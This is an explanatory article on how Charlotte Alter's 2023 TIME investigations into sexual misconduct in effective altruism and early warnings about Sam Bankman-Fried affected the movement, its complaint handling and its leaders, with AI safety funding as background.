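# The effects of Charlotte Alter's 2023 TIME reports on effective altruism and AI safety

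## Effective altruism after FTX, and what TIME reported

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its main causes include global health, animal welfare and the risks of artificial intelligence. In early 2023 the TIME journalist Charlotte Alter published two investigations of the movement. The first (the misconduct report, 3 February) covered sexual harassment and abuse in the community. The second (the warnings report, 15 March) covered early warnings to EA leaders about Sam Bankman-Fried. He was one of the movement's two biggest donors, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed four months earlier. EA was already in trouble over FTX when both articles came out, so it is hard to tell how much the articles changed.

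Effective altruism (EA) began in Oxford. *Want to Do More Good?* (Bajekal, 2022) traces it to 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. A careers advice group, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2012. Effective altruists rank problems by how big they are, how solvable they are and how few people are already working on them. Many of EA's leaders turned towards threats to future generations, including advanced AI, because so few people were working on them.

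AI safety, meaning research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has relied on EA-aligned money ever since. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates its first AI safety grants to 2015 and puts its technical safety grants at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of rough estimates, puts its 2025 grants for all kinds of AI safety work at about $400 million, compared with $60 million for the next funder on the list. Coefficient Giving also helped build the field's workforce. A training programme called MATS got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, started with five fellows, and now takes around 100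 at a time. An article about who hands out money and jobs in EA is therefore partly about AI safety, even if it doesn't mention AI.

### Bankman-Fried, CEA and Effective Ventures

Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT when MacAskill persuaded him to take a high-paying finance job and give the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". In autumn 2017, he and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, founded the trading firm Alameda Research. Nearly all the early staff were effective altruists, and the founders planned to donate half the profits to EA causes. EA donors also provided the first capital. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who still funds AI safety work, lent about $110 million in the cryptocurrency Ether. TIME credited its account of this funding to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's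 ethics in 2018* (2022).

FTX launched in spring 2019. Its charitable arm for EA causes, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and committed more than $130 million within four months. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. By the sentencing judge's figures, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). When Alter was writing, Bankman-Fried had pleaded not guilty and was awaiting trial. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026.

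Until September 2022, "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA) meant both a legal umbrella and the project under it that runs EA conferences and the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. The umbrella then renamed itself Effective Ventures (EV), and the project kept the old name. EV consisted of two charities, one British and one American. 80,000 Hours' *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* lists CEA, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours among EV's projects. (80,000 Hours completed its exit in 2025.) Each project had its own head, but EV's trustees were responsible for all of them.

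At the end of 2022, the British charity's five trustees included MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, who had run the Future Fund; Tasha McCauley, who also sat on OpenAI's board; and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who resigned in February 2023, after the misconduct report. Two of the five had roles with FTX's charities, which made it unclear at any given time whether they were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). But the regulator found no sign that they had mishandled a conflict of interest over FTX's donations.

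Complaints about people in EA go to the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). *The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) describes the team's limited options. Julia Wise, who had done this work since 2016, and a few colleagues could talk to the accused, bar them from CEA events, tell other EA groups, or, very rarely, warn the public. If the person complaining did not want the accused to know, Wise had to decide after hearing only one side. The post describes 19 cases from about a year, and in two of them Wise kept someone out of CEA conferences. According to CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team also advises on risky projects and often has a say in event admissions without making the decision.

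Only months earlier, TIME had covered the movement warmly. Bajekal's August 2022 cover story, under the line "How to Do More Good", was largely a sympathetic profile of MacAskill. Bajekal, an editor at the magazine, disclosed having signed the Giving What We Can pledge and giving away about 15% of pretax income. The article did quote a critic, and it noted that the typical effective altruist was a white man in his twenties and that the movement lagged on gender diversity. Bankman-Fried appeared mainly as a funder. Replies to *Cover story on EA in Time magazine* (TW123, 2022) show that members were pleased with the article. It also mentioned Wise as one of CEA's first significant donors, and six months later Wise appeared in TIME again, answering for how the movement handled complaints.

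### The misconduct report

Alter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women connected to the movement told TIME that they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. To corroborate their accounts, the magazine spoke to others involved in the incidents and to people the women had confided in soon afterwards, and looked at documents and screenshots from the time. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest in three other US states and overseas.

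Many of the women would speak only anonymously. They feared for their careers, because a small number of people and organisations controlled the best jobs in EA. Many also asked TIME not to name the men. These terms are ordinary for this kind of reporting, but they mean a reader can't check most of the accounts, or even count how many men they concern.

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, one of those who spoke on the record, said that men at informal EA gatherings had pressed her three times in one year to join polyamorous groups. In November 2022, after a harassment incident that she declined to describe publicly, she wrote on the EA Forum that the culture was hostile to women. One commenter called the post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and she eventually took it down. Several women told TIME that the community's reaction to their complaints had hurt as much as the misconduct.

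The women held EA itself partly responsible. They pointed to its mostly male membership (more than 70%, according to a 2020 survey), to the Bay Area community, where people worked together, lived together and dated each other, and to the overlap with the "rationalists", a tech-heavy subculture devoted to clear reasoning. They also said that a mission to save humanity let men seem good regardless of how they behaved in private. Several named polyamory as a key cause, saying it gave men who controlled careers a high-minded way to recruit younger women.

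The evidence for polyamory as a cause is thin. TIME found no current data on how common it was in EA, offered one former EA data scientist's guess of 30%, and acknowledged that plenty of people, including many women, take part willingly. The point about jobs seems stronger to the extent that it also explains why so few women would give their names, though fear of reprisal doesn't show that reprisals happened.

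Alter gave the most space to a case from a shared house in San Francisco. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and the house hosted EA events but had no formal tie to the movement. In late 2021 an ex-girlfriend of the man who co-led the house accused him of sexual misconduct, and the woman who co-led it with him made her own complaint. He denied both allegations and said his co-leader was using them to keep control of the house. The two women said a mediator had discouraged them from going to the police. The mediator told TIME that her words had been misrepresented, and that involving the police can retraumatise people.

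Meanwhile the residents debated the matter in a shared document. One of them assumed that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and calculated a 27% to 96% chance of living with such a person. The figures match a household of about 31 people, each treated as an independent draw (1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 0.27 and 1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96). But the residents had to decide about an accusation against one particular man, and the calculation gives the odds for a house in which nobody has been accused.

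Wise did not deny that harassment had happened in EA, but she questioned whether the movement was to blame, because some of the accused had only a loose connection to it and the problem might belong as much to the Bay Area as to EA. She told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. But EA has no membership roll, official leadership or formal complaints process, so she argued that it is hard to say whether misconduct is more common there than in society at large.

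That seems right, and without a denominator neither the women nor Wise can show whether EA is worse than elsewhere. Her 2022 post had said that, as far as she could tell, EA was "not that different" from other communities. The figure of 20 is close to the 19 cases in the post. If it counts the same sort of thing, it covers more than sexual misconduct, because those cases include a reported sexual assault and unwanted touching, but also a person who overstated their accomplishments and a grant that might have embarrassed a funder.

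TIME quoted from the same post in a way that oversimplified it. Wise had listed seven pairs of competing aims. The article took phrases from five of the pairs and sorted them into two opposing sides, with giving people "a second or third chance" on the lenient side. Wise had paired second chances with the point that EA should not try to be a rehabilitation space. In February 2023 she added a note that she had meant things like inappropriate comments, not assault.

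The article touches on AI through the people it describes and their careers. Some residents of the San Francisco house were AI researchers. Sonia Joseph, the other woman whom Alter named and wrote about at length, was 22 and starting out in AI research in 2018 when she met a prominent man in the field who had ties to EA and was nearly twice her age. Joseph said that he defended sexual relationships between older men and very young women, and that she felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed to TIME that Joseph had told her about the meeting. A second woman, who had dated the same man some years earlier, accused him of sexual assault. Another woman said that an influential man in EA, whose role included steering promising students towards coveted jobs, arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she then found that he expected her to stay at his home, where he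 made a sexual remark to her.

Alter did not say whether that job had anything to do with AI. The article names no AI laboratory and never uses the phrase "AI safety". Its connection to the field is the overlap in people, housing and hiring.

### The warnings report

For her second TIME investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, Alter interviewed seven people familiar with the matter and reviewed emails and other documents from the period. Semafor had already reported in November 2022 that effective altruists were arguing about Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018. Alter mainly added the names of the leaders who had heard the warnings.

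The dispute started inside Alameda within months of its founding. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there at the time, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. She said Bankman-Fried made no distinction between the firm's own capital and its trading capital. Early executives believed he had promised to hold only 40% of the company and had then registered himself as sole owner. Three former employees said he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

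In early April 2018, four Alameda Research executives called Sam Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive, and threatened to quit if he refused. He left without speaking and came back the next day to say no. The other four members of the management team resigned, and so did roughly half of the 30 staff.

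Four people with knowledge of the discussions said that, around the time of the confrontation and in the months after it, Mac Aulay and others warned three EA leaders about Bankman-Fried: MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The evidence is fullest for MacAskill. According to four people and a set of emails, at least three people cautioned him in 2018 and 2019, and one person wrote in an email that he had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Sources also said that MacAskill and Beckstead had heard repeatedly that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and had been caught lying. The article gives much less detail about Karnofsky.

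The most vivid testimony is second-hand and comes from Bouscal, who was with Mac Aulay in Stockholm airport in late 2018 while Mac Aulay was on the phone to MacAskill. After speaking to Mac Aulay straight after the call, Bouscal believed that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. TIME disclosed that the two women had once dated and remained close friends, and it did not quote Mac Aulay herself. A senior member of the community said that some EA leaders already distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics from her time at CEA, which may partly explain why the warnings were not heeded.

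TIME's report lacks the leaders' side of these conversations. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an independent investigation that had begun in December 2022, and Karnofsky did not respond. TIME acknowledged that it was not entirely clear how the leaders had reacted. It did establish that senior figures were debating Bankman-Fried's seat on CEA's board by the end of 2018 and that he left in 2019, though CEA would not say why.

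The leaders maintained their relationship with Bankman-Fried despite the warnings. Beckstead later ran the Future Fund, which gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months of 2022. Of that, TIME counted about $33 million for organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, a donor-advice group where he was an adviser; $13.9 million to CEA; and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute, whose advisory board he chaired. That year MacAskill also vouched for Bankman-Fried in text messages to Elon Musk. One former colleague attributed the second chance to greed for access to money. If so, the leaders wanted the money for their cause. The grants went to institutions, and Bajekal had reported a few months earlier that MacAskill lived on £26,000 a year and gave away the rest of his income.

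TIME reported that nobody had alleged criminal behaviour by EA's leaders. None of the people who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 said they had warned of specific crimes, and none had foreseen a fraud on the scale that prosecutors later alleged. They could hardly have done so at the April 2018 meeting, since FTX did not exist until a year later and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019. But the departing managers did have a case, partly in writing, that Bankman-Fried lied to colleagues and could not account for the firm's money. Even without suspecting a crime, a charity might think that reason enough to keep someone off its board or to ask harder questions before taking his donations.

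## The misconduct report and the handling of complaints

The misconduct report's most easily traced effect is the resignation of Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of EV. TIME had reported that an unnamed man expected a job candidate to stay at his home in Britain, and later that month EV identified him as Cotton-Barratt. EA Forum readers then questioned Julia Wise at length, and her answers make it fairly easy to work out who knew what and when.

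### The Cotton-Barratt case

The interview took place more than five years before the article. Cotton-Barratt joined the board in 2020, and in 2021 the woman told Wise about him. Wise said that she and Cotton-Barratt were friends, but the two women went ahead because they couldn't think of a better option. The woman still thought it was unhealthy for EA that powerful people were so entangled. Wise then talked to Cotton-Barratt about his behaviour and warned several of his colleagues, so that they could step in if it happened again. The researchers he mentored got an email inviting them to bring any concerns to Wise. He apologised to the woman, who wrote to Wise that she felt relieved.

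That might have been reasonable for a single old complaint, but Wise knew of other cases. She had already heard about one from a third party. She found another by asking a woman on a hunch, and Cotton-Barratt told her about a fourth a few months before the article came out. She did not contact the woman in the fourth case. She had told her manager, Nicole Ross, part of the story. She had also told Toby Ord, then a member of the same board, but she went to him as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and doesn't remember whether they discussed the board.

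On 3 February 2023, the day the article appeared, Wise told everyone on both EV boards. Cotton-Barratt resigned on 11 February. He also gave up his role with Wytham Abbey, a conference venue, and stopped helping to organise a summit on existential risk. The four remaining trustees, including Zabel and Beckstead, announced that an outside law firm would investigate his behaviour and the Community Health team's response. They noted that his account of the incident differed from the published one in "scope and emphasis", but that he believed he had made significant mistakes and regretted his behaviour in other cases too.

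One reader asked whether anyone would ever have investigated or removed him without the article. Wise replied that she hoped she would eventually have seen there was more to do, including telling the board, but that she might not have. She wrote that the article "is what prompted me to realize I hadn't properly dealt with everything here".

This is unusually direct evidence that the article brought the complaint to the boards, and it comes from someone with good reason to say she would have told them anyway. The FTX scandal isn't a rival explanation, because nothing in it would have led her to raise this complaint with them. Wise learned nothing new about the interview from the article, since she had known about it for two years. Presumably, seeing the story in a national magazine made her treat it as a matter for the boards.

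### What the investigators found

The two EV charities hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, which interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women, and read messages from the time. Effective Ventures published the boards' conclusions in 2024. The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had on multiple occasions expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that his advances had upset several of them. Some of this happened after Wise had told him such behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he ignored a request to stop making contact. He had recused himself in at least one professional setting, but did not consistently acknowledge other possible conflicts of interest. The boards called this sexual misconduct and said he should have foreseen at least part of the harm.

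They banned him from EV's events, jobs and coworking spaces for two years, counting from his resignation, so much of the ban had already passed when they announced it. He also had to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning, and to appeal to the boards if he wanted to attend overnight events after 11 February 2025. The ban's reach was limited because EV was breaking up into separate organisations, and its boards could bind a project only while it belonged to EV.

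Cotton-Barratt replied that he would abide by the restrictions. "I deeply regret my actions, which were wrong and harmful," he wrote, and he called the overall impression from the findings "broadly accurate". He had told the boards that the finding about repeated contact confused him, and he published a separate document with his views on each point.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, to protect the women's anonymity, and Effective Ventures advised readers to put less weight on the conclusions than they would if they could see the evidence. The investigators started from the women Wise already knew about, so their work doesn't show how many others there might have been.

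Some readers vouched for Cotton-Barratt's character. Jonas Vollmer, who had worked with him, wrote that Cotton-Barratt did not fit the pattern of a manipulator and had failed to understand other people's emotions. Many readers upvoted the comment. Another member objected that a man's good standing with his colleagues is very weak evidence of how he treats junior women. The objection seems right, because Cotton-Barratt had been in good standing for years while complaints about him accumulated.

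The boards also found that the Community Health team had made important mistakes, none of them intentional. They considered suspending or firing people but decided against it. Wise had investigated a friend. The boards had no clear evidence that this biased her, but the team had no formal way of passing such a case to someone else. It also had no clear policy on when to tell the boards. Ross knew only part of the story and the rest of the team knew none of it, so almost nobody could check Wise's decisions. The boards ordered the team to write formal policies on conflicts of interest and escalation, which EV's lawyers would have to approve. They also began asking the team about candidates before appointing new trustees.

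### A complaint before and after the review

The team had meanwhile spent several months on its own review, with advice from seven professionals in HR, law, consulting and ombuds work. If the 2021 complaint had arrived after that review, someone other than Wise would have handled it, because the team lowered its bar for what counts as a personal conflict of interest. A second caseworker or a manager would normally have looked at it too, especially as it concerned someone powerful. The team would have been more willing to contact other women, including the one Wise never called. A new system would have flagged complaints about the same man that reached different caseworkers, and automatic reminders would have prompted the team to return to old cases. The team would also have been more inclined to tell boards, lawyers or HR departments.

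The hardest case is a complaint against the team's own bosses. In 2021 Cotton-Barratt was a trustee of the charity that employed Wise, and she later said that she hadn't properly thought this through. For such cases the team planned to seek an independent view from someone outside EV, but it warned that it might not always find someone suitable and willing. Separating the team from CEA would have been a more thorough fix. The team was considering this during the investigation, according to CEA's *Community Health & Special Projects*, but it was still part of CEA when the next big case arose.

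The article did not cause all of these changes. Wise had already handed most complaints to a colleague, Catherine Low, in the two months before it appeared, for unrelated reasons, and the team had been double-checking more of its cases since Low joined in late 2021. In December 2022, Low had begun a study of women's experiences after some "very sad posts" on the Forum, as she explained in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people*. When Chana Messinger, the team's interim head, announced the internal review, CEA's interim chief said in the same discussion that, before the case broke, an outside firm had offered to audit the team. He put the chance of going ahead with the audit at about 70% and added that similar reviews in the past had brought mixed results.

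So the team was growing and getting more second opinions regardless of the misconduct report. The rules on conflicts and escalation are easier to credit to the report, because they came from inquiries that probably would not have happened without it.

### Is EA worse than other places?

The Community Health team also went through the article case by case on the EA Forum. It had learned about the man in the San Francisco house about a year earlier and had decided to keep him out of its events. It thought another of the accused might be a man it had barred almost five years before. The mediator had last come to an EA conference around five years earlier, and the team had never referred anyone to her. The team knew nothing about two of the other incidents. It promised to share more about the job interview the following week.

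These answers give some support to Wise's doubts about whether EA is responsible for people only loosely connected to it. But the one case the team could not yet discuss turned out to involve a trustee.

The numbers were also disputed. A writer on the EA Forum claimed she had identified 30 incidents of rape or abuse with strong ties to EA, and 14 more in neighbouring circles. CEA replied that it knew of no connection between EA and most of the people in the information she had sent. It said that four might have been involved in EA at some point, and that it would not let them into its events.

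Defenders of the movement argued more generally that nobody had shown EA to be worse than comparable groups. A volunteer in Denmark, due to teach a workshop for gifted high-school students that April, asked other members what to tell the organisers about the article. One suggested saying that most movements have this problem and that there is little reason to think EA is much better or worse. The volunteer thought this would sound dismissive, and would have walked away from anyone who said it. Other members added to the risk factors the women had named: people in EA are young, and they often get money directly from others in the same social circle.

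It is hard to learn much more from the existing figures. TIME reported more than 6,000 attendees at EA's main conferences in 2022, so Wise's yearly complaints come to roughly one for every 300 attendees. Not all of those complaints were about sexual misconduct, but many of the women in the article first reported their experiences to TIME, so the true number could be much higher. There is also no comparable figure for another movement. Low's study, which used existing data and new interviews, might have helped. The team completed it and sent recommendations to EA organisations, but later said that bureaucratic obstacles had kept it from publishing a write-up.

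The women's main complaint, though, was that a few people controlled the jobs and that women who spoke up were treated badly, which doesn't depend on the base rate. The Cotton-Barratt case fits the first part well, since he had influence over careers and sat on the board of the charity that would handle a complaint about him. It fits the second part less well, since the woman was at first satisfied with Wise's help. The mediator is a better example of the second. She told TIME that she had been involved with one accused man while advising on a claim against him, though she did not consider it an official mediation.

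Keerthana Gopalakrishnan had not taken her own case to the team. She wrote on the Forum that, after thinking it through, she would explain why she had spoken to TIME. She also asked about the mediator, who she had heard was handling cases for the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that runs reasoning workshops, as well. Low replied that she knew nothing about that group's processes and suggested writing to it directly.

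Kelsey Piper, a member of the movement, described a similar problem in *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), published in Vox's Future Perfect section. An employee can go to HR and a conference guest can go to the organisers, but a woman harassed at a private dinner has nobody obvious to tell. Anyone can hold an "EA party", and most volunteers lack the skills to find out what happened without hurting the victim further. Piper considered giving CEA a much larger policing role, but she doubted that it had the resources and warned that a failed attempt could leave people thinking they were protected when they weren't. The later reforms improved how the team handles the complaints it receives, but it still can't do much about private dinners.

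A woman writing as Lucretia, one of TIME's sources, blamed Silicon Valley more than EA. She described a scene of shared houses and parties where wealthy men in AI had power over newcomers, and she argued that unchecked abuse there could itself be an AI safety problem. She also wanted more women in alignment research. She thanked EA Forum members for trying to deal with the issue and said their efforts made the distress of talking to a journalist more worthwhile. She advised women that companies with HR departments may be safer than the house-party scene.

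Some women thought the reaction had gone too far. In the comments on the statement by Zabel and colleagues, one anonymous woman wrote that the team's original response to Cotton-Barratt was what she would have wanted for herself. Another said she would now never report anything to the team, for fear of what might follow. Two anonymous comments are weak evidence, but if many women felt this way, the publicity may have deterred some of them from making complaints, although it was supposed to make reporting more likely.

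### The 2026 case

Three years after the misconduct report, a former member of CEA's events team published an account of sexual harassment at CEA itself. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) wrote that a male colleague sent a long document to HR, the chief executive and three others in November 2024. It contained sexualised passages about her, speculation about her mental health and remarks on her private life. At least 11 people eventually had access to it, in an organisation of about 50.

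Nobody told Fran officially, but one recipient told her privately and asked her not to tell HR. She then contacted the Community Health team. As she understands it, the team tried to intervene, but CEA said this was a matter for HR. After nine months with no action, she made a formal complaint in August 2025.

Two outside legal reviews followed. In the first, CEA's own lawyers did the interviews and an external lawyer concluded that the document was harassment. CEA ordered the two employees to have no contact, but it let the man keep working in the same office as the woman and attending events she organised. It suggested measures such as "designated walking paths" and "assigned meal times". She resigned and appealed to the board. The second investigator found sexual harassment under the UK's Equality Act, and found that CEA had not taken the reasonable steps to prevent it that British law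 requires of employers.

The colleague resigned after a process that CEA had started. CEA also hired an experienced HR manager, introduced a policy on professional and personal relationships, and reached a settlement with Fran that left her free to publish. She welcomed the HR manager but thought the new policy did not address the problem. She argued that CEA had already rewritten its anti-harassment policy after the Cotton-Barratt case. In her own case, the colleague had sent the evidence to several of the people who were supposed to receive reports of harassment, and in her view they did not need a clearer rule to know that something was wrong.

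CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, apologised publicly and said he was among those who had failed to act. He said the document had arrived as a complaint about a colleague, and that staff had been "too focused on following a standard HR process" to see that the document itself was harmful. He added that it would be naive to expect ordinary HR training to fix everything. Fran found the explanation illogical. She replied that a document sent to five people was not a confidential HR complaint, and that without the one colleague who broke ranks she could never have complained. Other readers made the same objection, and one asked how "walking paths" could be part of any standard process. Another partly defended CEA, arguing that the author had done most of the inappropriate sharing and that HR had reason to show the document to the lawyers and the chief operating officer.

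This case is an imperfect test of the 2023 and 2024 reforms, because they mainly concerned how the Community Health team handles complaints from the wider movement, and CEA kept that team out of it. But Robinson had posted the EV boards' findings on Cotton-Barratt earlier in the year he received the document. The boards put much of the blame on one person making decisions with too few others involved. This time many people were involved, including the chief executive, and none of them started an investigation. That supports Fran's view that written policy was not the main problem.

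She also wondered why CEA responded so much more strongly the second time. By then the second investigator had reported, she had told the board that she would write about her experience, and a respected senior man in the movement had contacted Robinson on her behalf. She said she couldn't tell which of these was the reason.

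## The warnings about Bankman-Fried and the change of leadership

Some of what the warnings report described on 15 March 2023 had been public since November 2022. That month, citing one person with knowledge of the discussions, Semafor reported that CEA's trustees had considered allegations about Bankman-Fried's business ethics in 2018 and taken no action. Mac Aulay also said on Twitter that she and several colleagues had left Alameda Research in April 2018, partly over "risk management and business ethics". Gideon Lewis-Kraus then argued in his New Yorker article *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* that EA's leaders could not have known FTX would collapse but had strong reasons not to listen to warnings.

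Two inquiries had also begun before the article appeared, so it can't have caused them. EV reported the bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, the charity regulator for England and Wales, on 19 November 2022, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December. That month EV also launched an outside investigation, which the law firm Mintz carried out.

TIME added the leaders' names to Semafor's account, along with the departing managers' written accusations, including the line "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". It also reported that CEA had looked into its own dealings with Alameda in 2019. One person whom the investigators contacted said that MacAskill had done part of the work. This account rests on that one anonymous source, and an EA Forum member who had looked into the affair independently had never heard of such an investigation. If the account is correct,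 MacAskill helped to judge warnings that he and others had received.

### Could anyone have predicted the fraud?

Ben West had quit Alameda in early 2018, after about three months, in the same walkout as Bouscal. He thought TIME's argument was imprecise, so he began his reply on the EA Forum by restating it more clearly. In his version, the effective altruists who worked at Alameda before FTX existed left too early to see any misuse of FTX customers' money, but they had learned enough about Bankman-Fried's character to predict that something bad would happen. The argument concludes that EA's leaders are partly responsible for the collapse because these people told them and they did too little.

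West doubted that he and his colleagues had known enough to make such a prediction. The problems he described were signs of poor management rather than theft. He had thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive, who never prepared for their one-to-one meetings and played video games instead of talking to him. He also recalled that Alameda made less money in those months than it would have by buying and holding bitcoin.

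Some of West's experience also conflicted with TIME's account. One of the magazine's sources said Bankman-Fried had told him, "I could destroy you", and boasted that MacAskill and Karnofsky would take his side. But West said Bankman-Fried had been fine with him advising job candidates not to join. Alameda had also paid West in cash for shares that he and Bankman-Fried had only discussed, although most start-ups would have given nothing to someone who left so soon.

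West conceded that he could have predicted FTX would keep bad accounts, because Alameda had done so as a start-up. The scale of the problem still surprised him, because FTX had audited accounts and had passed checks by major investors.

Others who knew the early history were less forgiving. One person who had left Alameda wrote that these "were not normal startup problems", that the group had said so at the time, and that Bankman-Fried might never have become so rich if people had listened. The Forum member who had looked into the affair said many people had worried that Bankman-Fried would cause some kind of huge explosion or do something fairly fraudulent, though nobody had thought the exact scenario very likely. Such worries were a reason for caution even without a specific prediction. The same member had found the misconduct report misleading in many ways but thought this article was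 basically correct.

In a log of his predictions, Jonas Vollmer put the risk of FTX losing its customers' money at 10% a year in November 2021 and 5% in March 2022. He was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of any default on customer funds in 2022 was 1.3%. A well-informed person could therefore be fairly worried about FTX without knowing what was happening inside it.

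West seems right that the 2018 complaints did not make the later fraud predictable. But TIME also made a narrower claim, that leaders who had heard Bankman-Fried was dishonest went on vouching for him, and West's argument doesn't refute that. When Elon Musk asked in 2022 whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" To say that in good faith, MacAskill had to believe the old complaints were wrong or out of date, not just that they fell short of proving fraud. One Forum member suggested that EA's leaders could have kept taking Bankman-Fried's money without tying themselves so closely to him.

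Another member blamed the press. The member argued that people who preach higher moral standards make everyone else feel inadequate, and that the public enjoys catching them out, as it did with disgraced televangelists. The member also claimed that EA threatened the political outlook of TIME's editors. Others doubted this because TIME had run a flattering cover story on EA the year before. One replied that many journalists are activists who think EA does too little, and that EA was criticized because it had not listened to warnings. Resentment might explain some of the article's tone, but it doesn't affect whether MacAskill received the warnings, and he later confirmed that he had heard at least some of them.

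### What MacAskill said he knew

In April 2024, 13 months after the article, MacAskill (2024) wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* that he had heard about the Alameda dispute only after it happened, and had no view about who was more in the right. People who had left Alameda described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return. They also expected Alameda to fail, and he believed them. When Alameda and FTX became enormously successful, he concluded that the critics had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had grown up.

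MacAskill had some evidence for this. The investor most closely involved in the dispute had kept money in Alameda, though less than before. In 2022, people with old grievances advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or traded on FTX. One former employee wrote in March 2023 that, before the collapse, they had "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried. MacAskill also showed a draft of his account to several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

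A reader objected that this behaviour means little, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to its money. That is a fair point about grants and advisory roles, but it is weaker for the former colleague who kept most of his life savings on the exchange and so must have trusted it. MacAskill mentioned these savings in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal* (2024).

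The bigger gap in MacAskill's account is that it does not explain why he thought Bankman-Fried was honest, though it explains fairly well why he came to think the business was sound. Every complaint he lists concerns competence or appetite for risk, but TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay had specifically raised Bankman-Fried's honesty, his manoeuvring for full ownership of the firm and his relationships with subordinates. A Forum member asked MacAskill about the discrepancy on 23 April, and a week later another asked whether he planned to answer questions at all.

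Members also argued over whether to call the 2018 split a management dispute or an ethical one. One cited Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, in which the managers fall out with Bankman-Fried over whether to tell investors about $4 million that Alameda had misplaced. West checked the agenda for the meeting at which the managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out and found no mention of this issue. He thought it would be misleading to call it their central concern, though he wasn't sure that "benign management dispute" was right either. The managers did make a similar complaint in the planning document that TIME saw, where they accused Bankman-Fried of failing to tell investors about poor performance.

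MacAskill explained why Bankman-Fried had left CEA's American board, which TIME's report had not done. After the split, MacAskill asked the investor whether Bankman-Fried should go, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee with no connection to Alameda later suggested easing him out. Bankman-Fried brought no particular skills or diversity to the board, and CEA now employed some of the people who were unhappy with him. By MacAskill's account, Bankman-Fried agreed to step down in mid-2019 as part of a wider reform and was not removed for misconduct.

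MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he had no memory of threatening anyone and had been distressed to read the claim that he had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. He said he had contacted her and they agreed that the conversation had been heated, but she did not think he had meant to intimidate her. He also remembered the conversation as being about something other than Alameda. One Forum member found it easy to believe that there had been an argument and no threat, but hard to believe that it had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried, since Bouscal was unlikely to be wrong about the subject. Neither version comes directly from Mac Aulay. Bouscal was relaying her impression of a phone call, and MacAskill was relaying what Mac Aulay told him years later.

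MacAskill regretted publicly praising Bankman-Fried, and wrote that he hated "how badly I misjudged him". He blamed a halo effect. Before he began advising the Future Fund, he had asked a successful crypto investor about Bankman-Fried and was told, "He is a god." He said he had introduced Bankman-Fried to Musk because Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a good investment and would leave him with more to give away. MacAskill was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away half of his fortune, which was worth over $200 billion.

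Some in EA's leadership had been less impressed with Bankman-Fried. A reader commenting on MacAskill's post quoted a message from a leaders' Slack channel that The New Yorker had printed. The sender warned that Bankman-Fried had a very bad reputation in some circles, that people closely associated him with EA, and that his reputation might get much worse. Vollmer said he had told one person about several specific worries, including reckless spending at FTX, and later found that this person had forgotten most of them. He had also approached the Community Health team, which he thought had too few resources to help, and nobody was responsible for collating such reports.

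MacAskill was speaking only for himself. Beckstead's statement on leaving EV's boards in 2023 did not mention the 2018 warnings, and Karnofsky had not responded to TIME's questions.

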